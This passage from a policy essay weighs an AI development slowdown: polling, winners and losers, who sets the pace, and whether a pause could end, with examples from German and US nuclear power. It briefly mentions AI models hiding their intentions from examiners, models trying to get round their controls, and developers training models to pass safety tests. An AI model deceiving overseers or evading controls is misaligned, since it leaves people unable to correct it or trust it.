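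The drawback of a slowdown that politicians mention most is losing to China. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that in December 2025, eight in ten voters still chose careful development over moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 voters in which a majority wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

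The threat does change some minds, though. An older poll by America's New Majority Project asked people the same question before and after they considered China becoming the world leader. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 per cent, but half still wanted limits. In the Gallup survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries and 80 per cent put safety rules before speed, so at least 59 per cent must have given both answers. They haven't yet had to choose between safety rules and the lead, but they would if the United States fell behind.

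None of these questions mentions a loss that respondents would personally notice, such as a smaller pension or a treatment that arrives too late to help a parent. Answers about delayed breakthroughs in general are weak evidence of how people would react to such losses.

### Who gains and who loses

Workers have the most obvious reason to want a slowdown. About seven in ten Americans in the Quinnipiac survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, who could imagine self-driving trucks running "24/7" on the motorway he uses. If a slowdown delayed those trucks by seven years, he could stay in his present job until he was 65, while a 25-year-old driver would gain only time to retrain.

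A limit on new models may not protect jobs. Employers are still putting today's models to use, and unless the limit stopped that too, they could go on replacing people. Workers who supported a slowdown to keep their jobs might lose them anyway and conclude that it had failed. A government that wanted to keep their support would need to help them directly, or at least avoid promising that a slowdown would save their jobs.

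For patients, the balance could be the reverse. Suppose a disease kills 20,000 people a year and a stronger model would lead to a treatment that saves half of them. A two-year delay would lead to 20,000 preventable deaths. The patients and their families would know what they were waiting for, and newspapers could name them, whereas nobody could identify the people saved if the same slowdown prevented a disaster. Exempting medical models would reduce the number of deaths, but only if narrower systems could find the treatment.

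Investors who had paid for growth that no longer came would lose money, and many of them don't think of themselves as investors in AI. If a pension fund held 30 per cent of its money in companies that depend on AI, and a slowdown cut the value of those shares by 30 per cent, the fund would lose 9 per cent of its value. Someone with $200,000 in the fund would lose $18,000. A person close to retirement would notice the loss more than a younger one, who might also buy shares at the lower price.

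Firms that use AI would keep the models they have, and their competitors would be limited to the same ones. The start-ups most at risk are those whose products won't work until a better model comes out. Dependence on AI may also grow during a slowdown. Peter Barnett warns that as AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the drawbacks of restraint will become more visible. He adds that companies might win support by claiming that future systems will bring benefits that have yet to appear. He therefore wants people to keep access to existing models.

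Communities near data centres are unusual because AI growth already burdens them. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* describes a survey in which nearly half of respondents opposed new AI data centres in their area and 21 per cent were in favour. A slowdown that reduced building would spare these communities noise and demand for electricity, though they would also lose construction work and tax revenue. But a cap on the share of compute used for research, like the one Larsen and Dean propose, moves chips to serving customers and could leave just as many data centres, in which case residents who supported it for the sake of their neighbourhood would gain nothing.

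The losers from a slowdown are often easier to organise than the winners. A company that loses billions of dollars will hire lobbyists, but a person whose chance of dying in a disaster falls slightly has little reason to act. Opponents can therefore weaken a slowdown even while most people still say they support it.

### Who has the right to set the pace

The companies that build AI are setting the limits that exist on it. Their best argument for doing so is that they can act quickly, without waiting for a law, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they delayed training runs. The companies also know more than any government about what their unreleased models can do.

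Karpf objects that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to commercial ambition, since it didn't stop the company from going public. His most specific criticism is about the evaluators who work inside Anthropic, where he puts entry-level salaries at around $400,000. If the evaluators earn as much, he expects the money to come from people deeply invested in Anthropic, and if they earn a fifth of that, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, which failed to stop the energy company's accounting fraud. He would rather have regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission hold AI companies liable for harm.

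The companies answer that they are also asking for legislation. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who wrote that the company would push for ways of deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". It also reports that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements. Amodei's essay called for government regulation too, so Karpf overstates when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Still, companies that help write a law can shape it to protect themselves from competitors, and Karpf's point about salaries remains valid until someone independent of the companies pays the evaluators.

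Limits that companies set also bind only the companies that agree to them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for example, rejected a coordinated slowdown in September. A company that is free to slow down on its own authority is also free to speed up, which is harder to defend to people who had no say in the decision.

Most people in two polls wanted government to oversee AI. In the June survey, voters preferred safety standards led by the government to standards led by companies by 62 to 24 per cent. In the Fox News poll that Balara reported, the tech industry was the most popular single choice to oversee AI, with 28 per cent. This was because the poll listed state governments, Congress and the president as separate answers, which split the 61 per cent who chose government.

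The public doesn't much trust politicians on AI either. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent said neither party would do a good job. In Gallup's survey, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48 per cent named the government and 37 per cent named each company. A body of experts with its own budget might therefore have the best claim to approve new models, provided elected politicians set the rules it applied.

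Experts can also object to how companies develop AI without wanting development to slow. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They object to AI companies using famous unsolved problems as a benchmark, which they say harms their field. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but regard solutions as only a proxy for the understanding that mathematicians want. A limit on capabilities would not meet this objection if companies kept using permitted models to solve famous problems, while a stronger model that helped people understand mathematics might. Campaigners for a slowdown therefore can't assume that everyone who is angry with AI companies supports one.

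### How politicians have responded

In September 2026, less than two months before the midterm elections, politicians began to think the subject could win them votes. Berkowitz reported that members of Congress were "begging" the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to keep it in session so that they could act. Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest, pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Judging by the June survey, a ban like that would be popular if the alternative were no regulation, but would lose heavily to a bill that required safety standards. Proposing a ban may mainly make weaker rules look moderate. In November, non-profit groups also sued five AI companies. A court can impose costs on a developer without a majority in Congress, but a lawsuit is little evidence of what most voters want.

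President Trump has changed his tone on AI several times. He has become more willing to admit that it has risks, but he has not accepted a binding limit. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

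Trump's position may not be popular. In the AP-NORC survey, 67 per cent disapproved of how he was handling AI. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 77 per cent of voters thought federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent. But a president can change what supporters think. In July, Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to tell YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC survey, taken after Trump had argued against slowing down, the gap was 22 points. Two polls by different organisations can't show that he caused the difference. If the gap keeps growing, though, a slowdown passed by one party could end when the other takes power.

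### Whether support depends on things going wrong

Politicians acted in September because of frightening news, and such news eventually stops. A successful slowdown could therefore weaken its own support, since people who saw no disasters might decide they never needed it.

A small model shows how this could happen. Suppose 45 per cent of people support a slowdown in quiet times, and each serious AI incident adds 10 points, half of which fade within a year. If r is the number of incidents per year, average support is

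45 + 10r / ln 2 ≈ 45 + 14r

In an example with invented numbers, support averages about 59 per cent when there is one incident a year. If the slowdown cuts incidents to one every four years, support drops to about 49 per cent, below a majority. If support in quiet times were 55 per cent, the slowdown would keep its majority however rare incidents became. The example shows that the level of support in quiet times matters more than the size of the reaction to bad news. Steady poll results on whether AI is developing "too fast" suggest that this level is fairly high, although public attention has risen and may fall again.

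Attention to other dangers has faded with time. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how people discover a problem with alarm, then realise how much they would have to give up to solve it, and gradually lose interest. Justin Gallagher found in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) that Americans rush to buy flood insurance after a flood, but that purchases fall back to their old level over several years, although the risk has not changed.

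Nuclear weapons offer the closest parallel. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer notes that 64 per cent of Americans called nuclear war the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent did in 1964. The 1963 test ban treaty had moved the superpowers' tests underground, out of sight, and much of the public pressure for stricter limits had gone. An AI slowdown that dealt with the most visible dangers could have the same effect.

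Even so, the 1963 treaty survived the loss of interest. Downs observed that institutions created while people are paying attention usually outlast that attention. Germany decided to give up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and closed its last reactors in April 2023, even though an energy crisis had made the drawbacks clear and polls showed a majority against the closures. A law can thus sustain a slowdown through years of public indifference, and even through some opposition, which a voluntary promise by companies probably could not. A law can also stay in force after the reasons for it have gone.

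AI incidents may not become rare during a slowdown, because a limit on new models would leave today's models in use, and criminals could go on misusing them. Each attack would remind people of the danger, but could also persuade them that the slowdown wasn't working.

Air travel shows that people can support strict safety rules for decades without regular disasters. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told ABC News that AI companies might come to define success as airlines do, by arriving on time and not crashing. Safety rules are easier for passengers to support than for users of AI, because passengers know what a crash would mean for them and can still fly while the rules apply. Aviation also learns from near misses. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of them from pilots and air traffic controllers and published the lessons. Evaluators inside AI companies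 could do something similar, for example by reporting each time a model tried to get round its controls and failed. If the companies allowed them to publish these reports, people would have evidence of the danger even in years when nobody was harmed.

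## Whether a temporary slowdown can be ended

Even if a slowdown lasts despite rivals, falling costs and elections, somebody still has to end it. Most people who want a slowdown hope it will lead to AI that is both safer and more capable. But during a long slowdown, people could become less willing to improve AI, or those who still wanted to could lose their political influence. The people with the power to lift the limits would then have little reason to do so, even after the limits had stopped being useful.

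### How a pause could become indefinite

Matthew Barnett, who argued that very long bans would be hard to enforce, also thought that governments might drift into one. His argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* goes roughly like this:

1. Governments pause AI until developers can prove that the next systems are safe.
2. Nobody can prove this, because an AI might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely.
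3. Governments fear the jump in capability that the overhang would allow.
4. People who like the pause for other reasons, such as workers who fear for their jobs, help to defend it.
5. Governments therefore keep extending the pause, or lift it very slowly.

In 2023, Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 per cent. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market and have no fixed, predictable end date. Advanced AI meant systems that could do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. An open-ended pause that was lifted after twelve years with a good outcome would therefore count as indefinite. He gave no calculation, so the range is only his personal judgement.

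The argument depends heavily on the word "prove" in its first step. Regulators approve drugs and aircraft on evidence that the risk is low enough, without requiring proof. One of Barnett's readers replied that a pause of decades would be worthwhile if it gave even a 20 per cent chance of becoming 80 per cent sure of safety. Carlsmith warns supporters of restraint not to demand a formal proof or an overwhelming consensus before lifting it, because waiting also has downsides.

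A pause could also drag on even if everyone agrees that it should end some day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time the date for launching a powerful AI arrives, the danger is immediate and most of the benefits are distant, so people decide to wait a little longer. Even people who don't procrastinate might keep delaying. Those in power are usually neither very old nor very ill, so they can wait for decades, and by the time they can't, younger people have replaced them.

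Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent endless delay in most cases. He worries more about it under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing. This is a problem for anyone designing a slowdown, because the arrangements that best prevent defection are also the hardest to end.

### Germany's three-month moratorium

Barnett's clearest example of a temporary pause that became permanent is German nuclear power. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*, the country got a quarter of its electricity from 17 reactors until March 2011. On March 14, three days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the government began a three-month moratorium to re-examine the reactors' safety. It shut down the seven oldest, and an eighth was already out of service. None of the eight restarted. On June 30, parliament voted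 to give up nuclear power, and the law that followed required the other nine reactors to close by the end of 2022. The last three ran a few months longer.

Germany had chosen this policy before the moratorium, though. *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, a chronology by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety, shows that Germany decided in 2002 to close its reactors after an average of 32 years and to ban new ones. A later government extended the reactors' lives in December 2010, three months before Fukushima, and the 2011 law restored the earlier plan. Germany's case suggests that a temporary pause is likely to become permanent if a strong political movement already wants a permanent ban. A pause on AI would carry the same risk if many of its supporters wanted a ban from the start.

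Other policies then came to depend on the closures. BASE calls the phase-out a central prerequisite for finding a permanent storage site for nuclear waste, because it fixes the amount of waste and separates the search from the old dispute over building reactors. Reopening the reactors would probably revive that dispute.

Some people still want to reverse the decision. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) describes the managers' letter to the government and a supporting report, according to which engineers could restore up to 14 reactors if dismantling stopped by January 2027. But the former managers concede that the plants' owners have no interest in running them again under present rules. The companies that might once have lobbied for nuclear power are now paying to dismantle the plants. Building small new reactors may not be easier,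 since experts in Germany's economics ministry doubt that they are ready for the market, as ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026) reported in September.

### American reactors

Barnett counts US regulation of nuclear power as an example of rules so strict that they work like a ban. Companies could legally apply to build reactors, yet nuclear capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening their requirements. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. No reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023, when a new unit opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Nuclear power also stalled because demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and natural gas became cheap.

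The lost reactors probably slowed American growth, but the country still became much richer. A long slowdown of AI might be tolerable too. Suppose it lowered economic growth from 3 to 2 per cent a year for ten years. People would end up about 9 per cent poorer than they could have been, though still 22 per cent richer than when the slowdown began. But if AI would have raised growth to 10 per cent, they would have less than half the income they could have had. Nuclear power is a weak guide to which case is more likely, because other power stations can make the same electricity, while there may be no substitute for advanced AI.

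American restraint has recently begun to reverse. Demand for electricity is rising again, partly because of AI data centres, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner planned to restart. Congress passed a law in the same year to speed up licensing, and President Trump ordered further changes in May 2025. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has since rewritten many of its rules:

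- In July 2026 it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, according to Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.
- In October it set out to finish most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months, where they had often taken years, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports.
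- A separate NRC rule lets it draw on earlier reviews by the Department of Energy or the Department of War.

The NRC's *First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years for High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor* (2026) announced the third permit of the year for an advanced reactor. A construction permit is only an early step toward a working power station, and the reversal took more than forty years to begin. Still, the reversal shows that strong demand can revive a technology after decades of restraint.

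Reversal was easier in the United States than in Germany because Americans had kept most of what they needed, including working reactors, trained staff and an office that could issue licences. An AI slowdown would likewise be easier to end if developers kept running today's models, researchers kept studying them, and regulators kept accepting applications, even if they refused most. Cost also makes Barnett's outcome less likely for AI than for nuclear power. Reactors became more expensive to build during the years of restraint, which reduced the pressure to allow them, whereas a forbidden AI model would become cheaper to build.

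### The lives lost by waiting

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could cure most diseases and slow ageing, a slowdown would cost lives, even if it also made a disaster less likely. A simple comparison needs several assumptions:

- There are 8 billion people, and 60 million of them die in a year without advanced AI.
- Developers could launch such an AI today, with a 20 per cent chance that it kills everyone.
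- If it proves safe, it prevents all other deaths from then on.
- Waiting a year lowers the chance of disaster and changes nothing else.
- Every death counts equally, and people not yet born don't count.

Launching today would cause 1.6 billion deaths on average, or 20 per cent of 8 billion. After a year's wait, 60 million people would have died and the remaining 7.94 billion would face the lower risk.

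| Chance of disaster after a year's wait | Expected deaths if people wait | Compared with launching today |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 1,569 million | 31 million fewer |
| 19.4% | 1,600 million | About the same |
| 19.8% | 1,632 million | 32 million more |

Waiting a year is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. If safe AI could prevent only half of all deaths, a cut of 0.3 points would be enough. A gradual rollout of cures wouldn't reduce the number of lives lost by waiting, because a year's delay would postpone every stage.

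The same calculation gives a reason to end a slowdown. If the risk had fallen to 1 per cent, launching would cause 80 million expected deaths. Another year of delay would be worthwhile only if it removed at least three-quarters of the remaining risk.

Carlsmith makes a similar comparison and adds the danger to civilisation from other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which he estimates at about 0.1 per cent a year. He concludes that a delay is worthwhile as long as each year of it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He thinks safety work could quite easily achieve that for some years, though maybe not for decades.

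### When to launch

Bostrom is in more of a hurry. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone, x, satisfied

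(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. But nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also works out the best delay. He assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. The best delay in years is then

(1 / r) × ln[ p(m + r) / (m − n) ]

Here p is the risk at the start, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it (0.105 if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, and 0.69 if it halves each year). The yearly death rate is m before launch and n after it, where n is 1/1,400. If the formula gives zero or less, people should launch at once.

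The result is very sensitive to m, the annual death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5 per cent, the average rate for people with 40 years left to live, but Carlsmith thinks this is too high. It would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, more than three times the actual number. The table compares Bostrom's figure with the actual rate of about 0.75 per cent.

| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.75% die each year |
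|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 20 years |

The lower rate is more accurate for the first few years. Over longer periods it understates the harm of waiting, because the people alive today die at a higher rate as they age. So when the best delay is long, its length is somewhere between the values in the two columns.

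Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should build the system quickly, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before using it widely. This would keep the pause short, but a developer would have to hold back just when it had the most to gain by going ahead.

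### People alive now and people not yet born

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had reached almost the opposite conclusion by counting everyone who might ever live. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1 per cent of the time in which people could settle them, while a disaster that ended humanity would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of such a disaster by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

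Barnett objects that this argument rests on four doubtful assumptions: that twice as many settled galaxies are twice as good, that people alive today can be replaced by others without moral loss, that the distant future counts as much as the present, and that a long delay would not change how good the eventual civilisation is. He finds the last especially weak, because people who worry that AI might not share human values should also expect human values to drift over millions of years.

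How long a delay is justified depends heavily on how much the distant future counts. If each year counted 1 per cent less than the year before, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about a year.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) deliberately considers only people alive now. Carlsmith calls leaving out future people a glaring moral omission when the whole future is at stake. Häggström, who at 58 has more to gain from early cures than most people, finds arguments for speeding up AI abhorrent in the present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic feared that people would cite it to support acceleration even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral view, which might form part of a better one, and wasn't giving an overall verdict.

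Even people alive today have different interests. Bostrom notes that those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. If healthy, prosperous people run a slowdown, they will tend to give those people's interests too little weight.

### Who could block the exit, and who could force it

A company that slows down alone doesn't need a rule for ending its pause, because the pause ends when a rival catches up. Bostrom sees a greater danger that a government moratorium would last too long, especially if it came from a political movement that had stigmatized superintelligence. A strict worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because AI development couldn't continue anywhere. A rule for ending a slowdown therefore matters most when governments impose the slowdown.

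| Exit condition | Who could block the exit | Who could force it too early |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Governments that extend the deadline | Nobody needs to, because the date arrives whether or not AI is safe |
| Safety milestone | Whoever sets or judges the tests, or a country that withholds evidence | Developers who train models to pass the tests or influence the judges |
| Vote to end | Any person or country with a veto | A majority that wants growth or fears falling behind |
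| Expiry unless renewed | A majority that renews out of habit | Any person or country whose consent the renewal needs |

Tying the end of a slowdown to a milestone rather than a fixed date allows it to depend on evidence, but safety tests can be less informative than they look. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing a safety test equals its risk of catastrophe. If that risk stayed the same between tests, a system with an 80 per cent risk would pass three in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. A system with a 20 per cent risk would pass all three 51 per cent of the time, and one with a 10 per cent risk would do so 73 per cent of the time. Three tests would therefore expose an extremely dangerous system but could hardly distinguish a 20 per cent risk from a 10 per cent risk. A law that required a risk below 1 per cent before the slowdown ended could prolong it for a very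 long time.

Secrecy is a further obstacle to milestones between countries, according to Carlsmith. An American company can show its secrets to an American regulator and expect the regulator to keep them from competitors. An international body would have both American and Chinese staff, so each country would expect its secrets to leak. Either country could then stall the process just by refusing to show its evidence.

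A slowdown that continues until politicians vote to end it can be much less likely to end than one that expires unless they renew it, even if their opinions are the same in both cases. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to end or renew a slowdown, and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of supporting it when the question comes up. If it continues until all three agree to end it, it has a 6 per cent chance of ending at each decision. If it expires unless all three renew it, the chance is 78 per cent.

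A rule with an expiry date can lapse even if it is popular. The American ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" lapsed in 2004 after ten years because the House never voted on a renewal, although polls showed that most people wanted to keep it. An AI slowdown could run for short terms but continue if, for example, two of three bodies agreed. Before each vote, independent experts could publish an estimate of how much another year would reduce the risk, so that politicians could compare it with the drawbacks of waiting.

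Barnett would avoid the problem by requiring developers to have licences and liability insurance instead of pausing all development. Regulators could then approve systems one at a time, with no ban to lift. But the history of American nuclear reactors shows that a licensing system can also stop nearly all new projects for decades.

### Powers that outlast the slowdown

Surveillance could continue after the limits on AI end. To show how long the effects of a controlling state can last, Barnett points out that people in the former East Germany are still more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians. This is evidence that attitudes can persist, but the East German secret police lost its powers within months of the fall of the Berlin Wall.

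American law offers a closer parallel. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers and set 16 of them to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 permanent. One of the other two, which the government had used to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, remained in force until 2020. So an expiry date doesn't do much to ensure that a law ends if legislators can remove the date when they renew the law.

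The reply is that a limited slowdown doesn't need such powers. Inspectors can count chips and check how a few large companies use them without reading anyone's private messages. Carlsmith adds that the body that approves AI systems doesn't have to control them, just as the agency that certifies aircraft doesn't build them. He thinks power would become dangerously concentrated mainly if countries merged their AI work into a single project, or if one country used military dominance to enforce the limits on everyone else.

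This reply is convincing for a slowdown of a few years that covers large data centres. It gets weaker as forbidden models get cheaper to train, and doesn't apply to a ban on research. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency and adding sunset clauses. Lawmakers could also put the limit and the inspectors' powers in separate laws, so that they could extend the limit without making the powers permanent.
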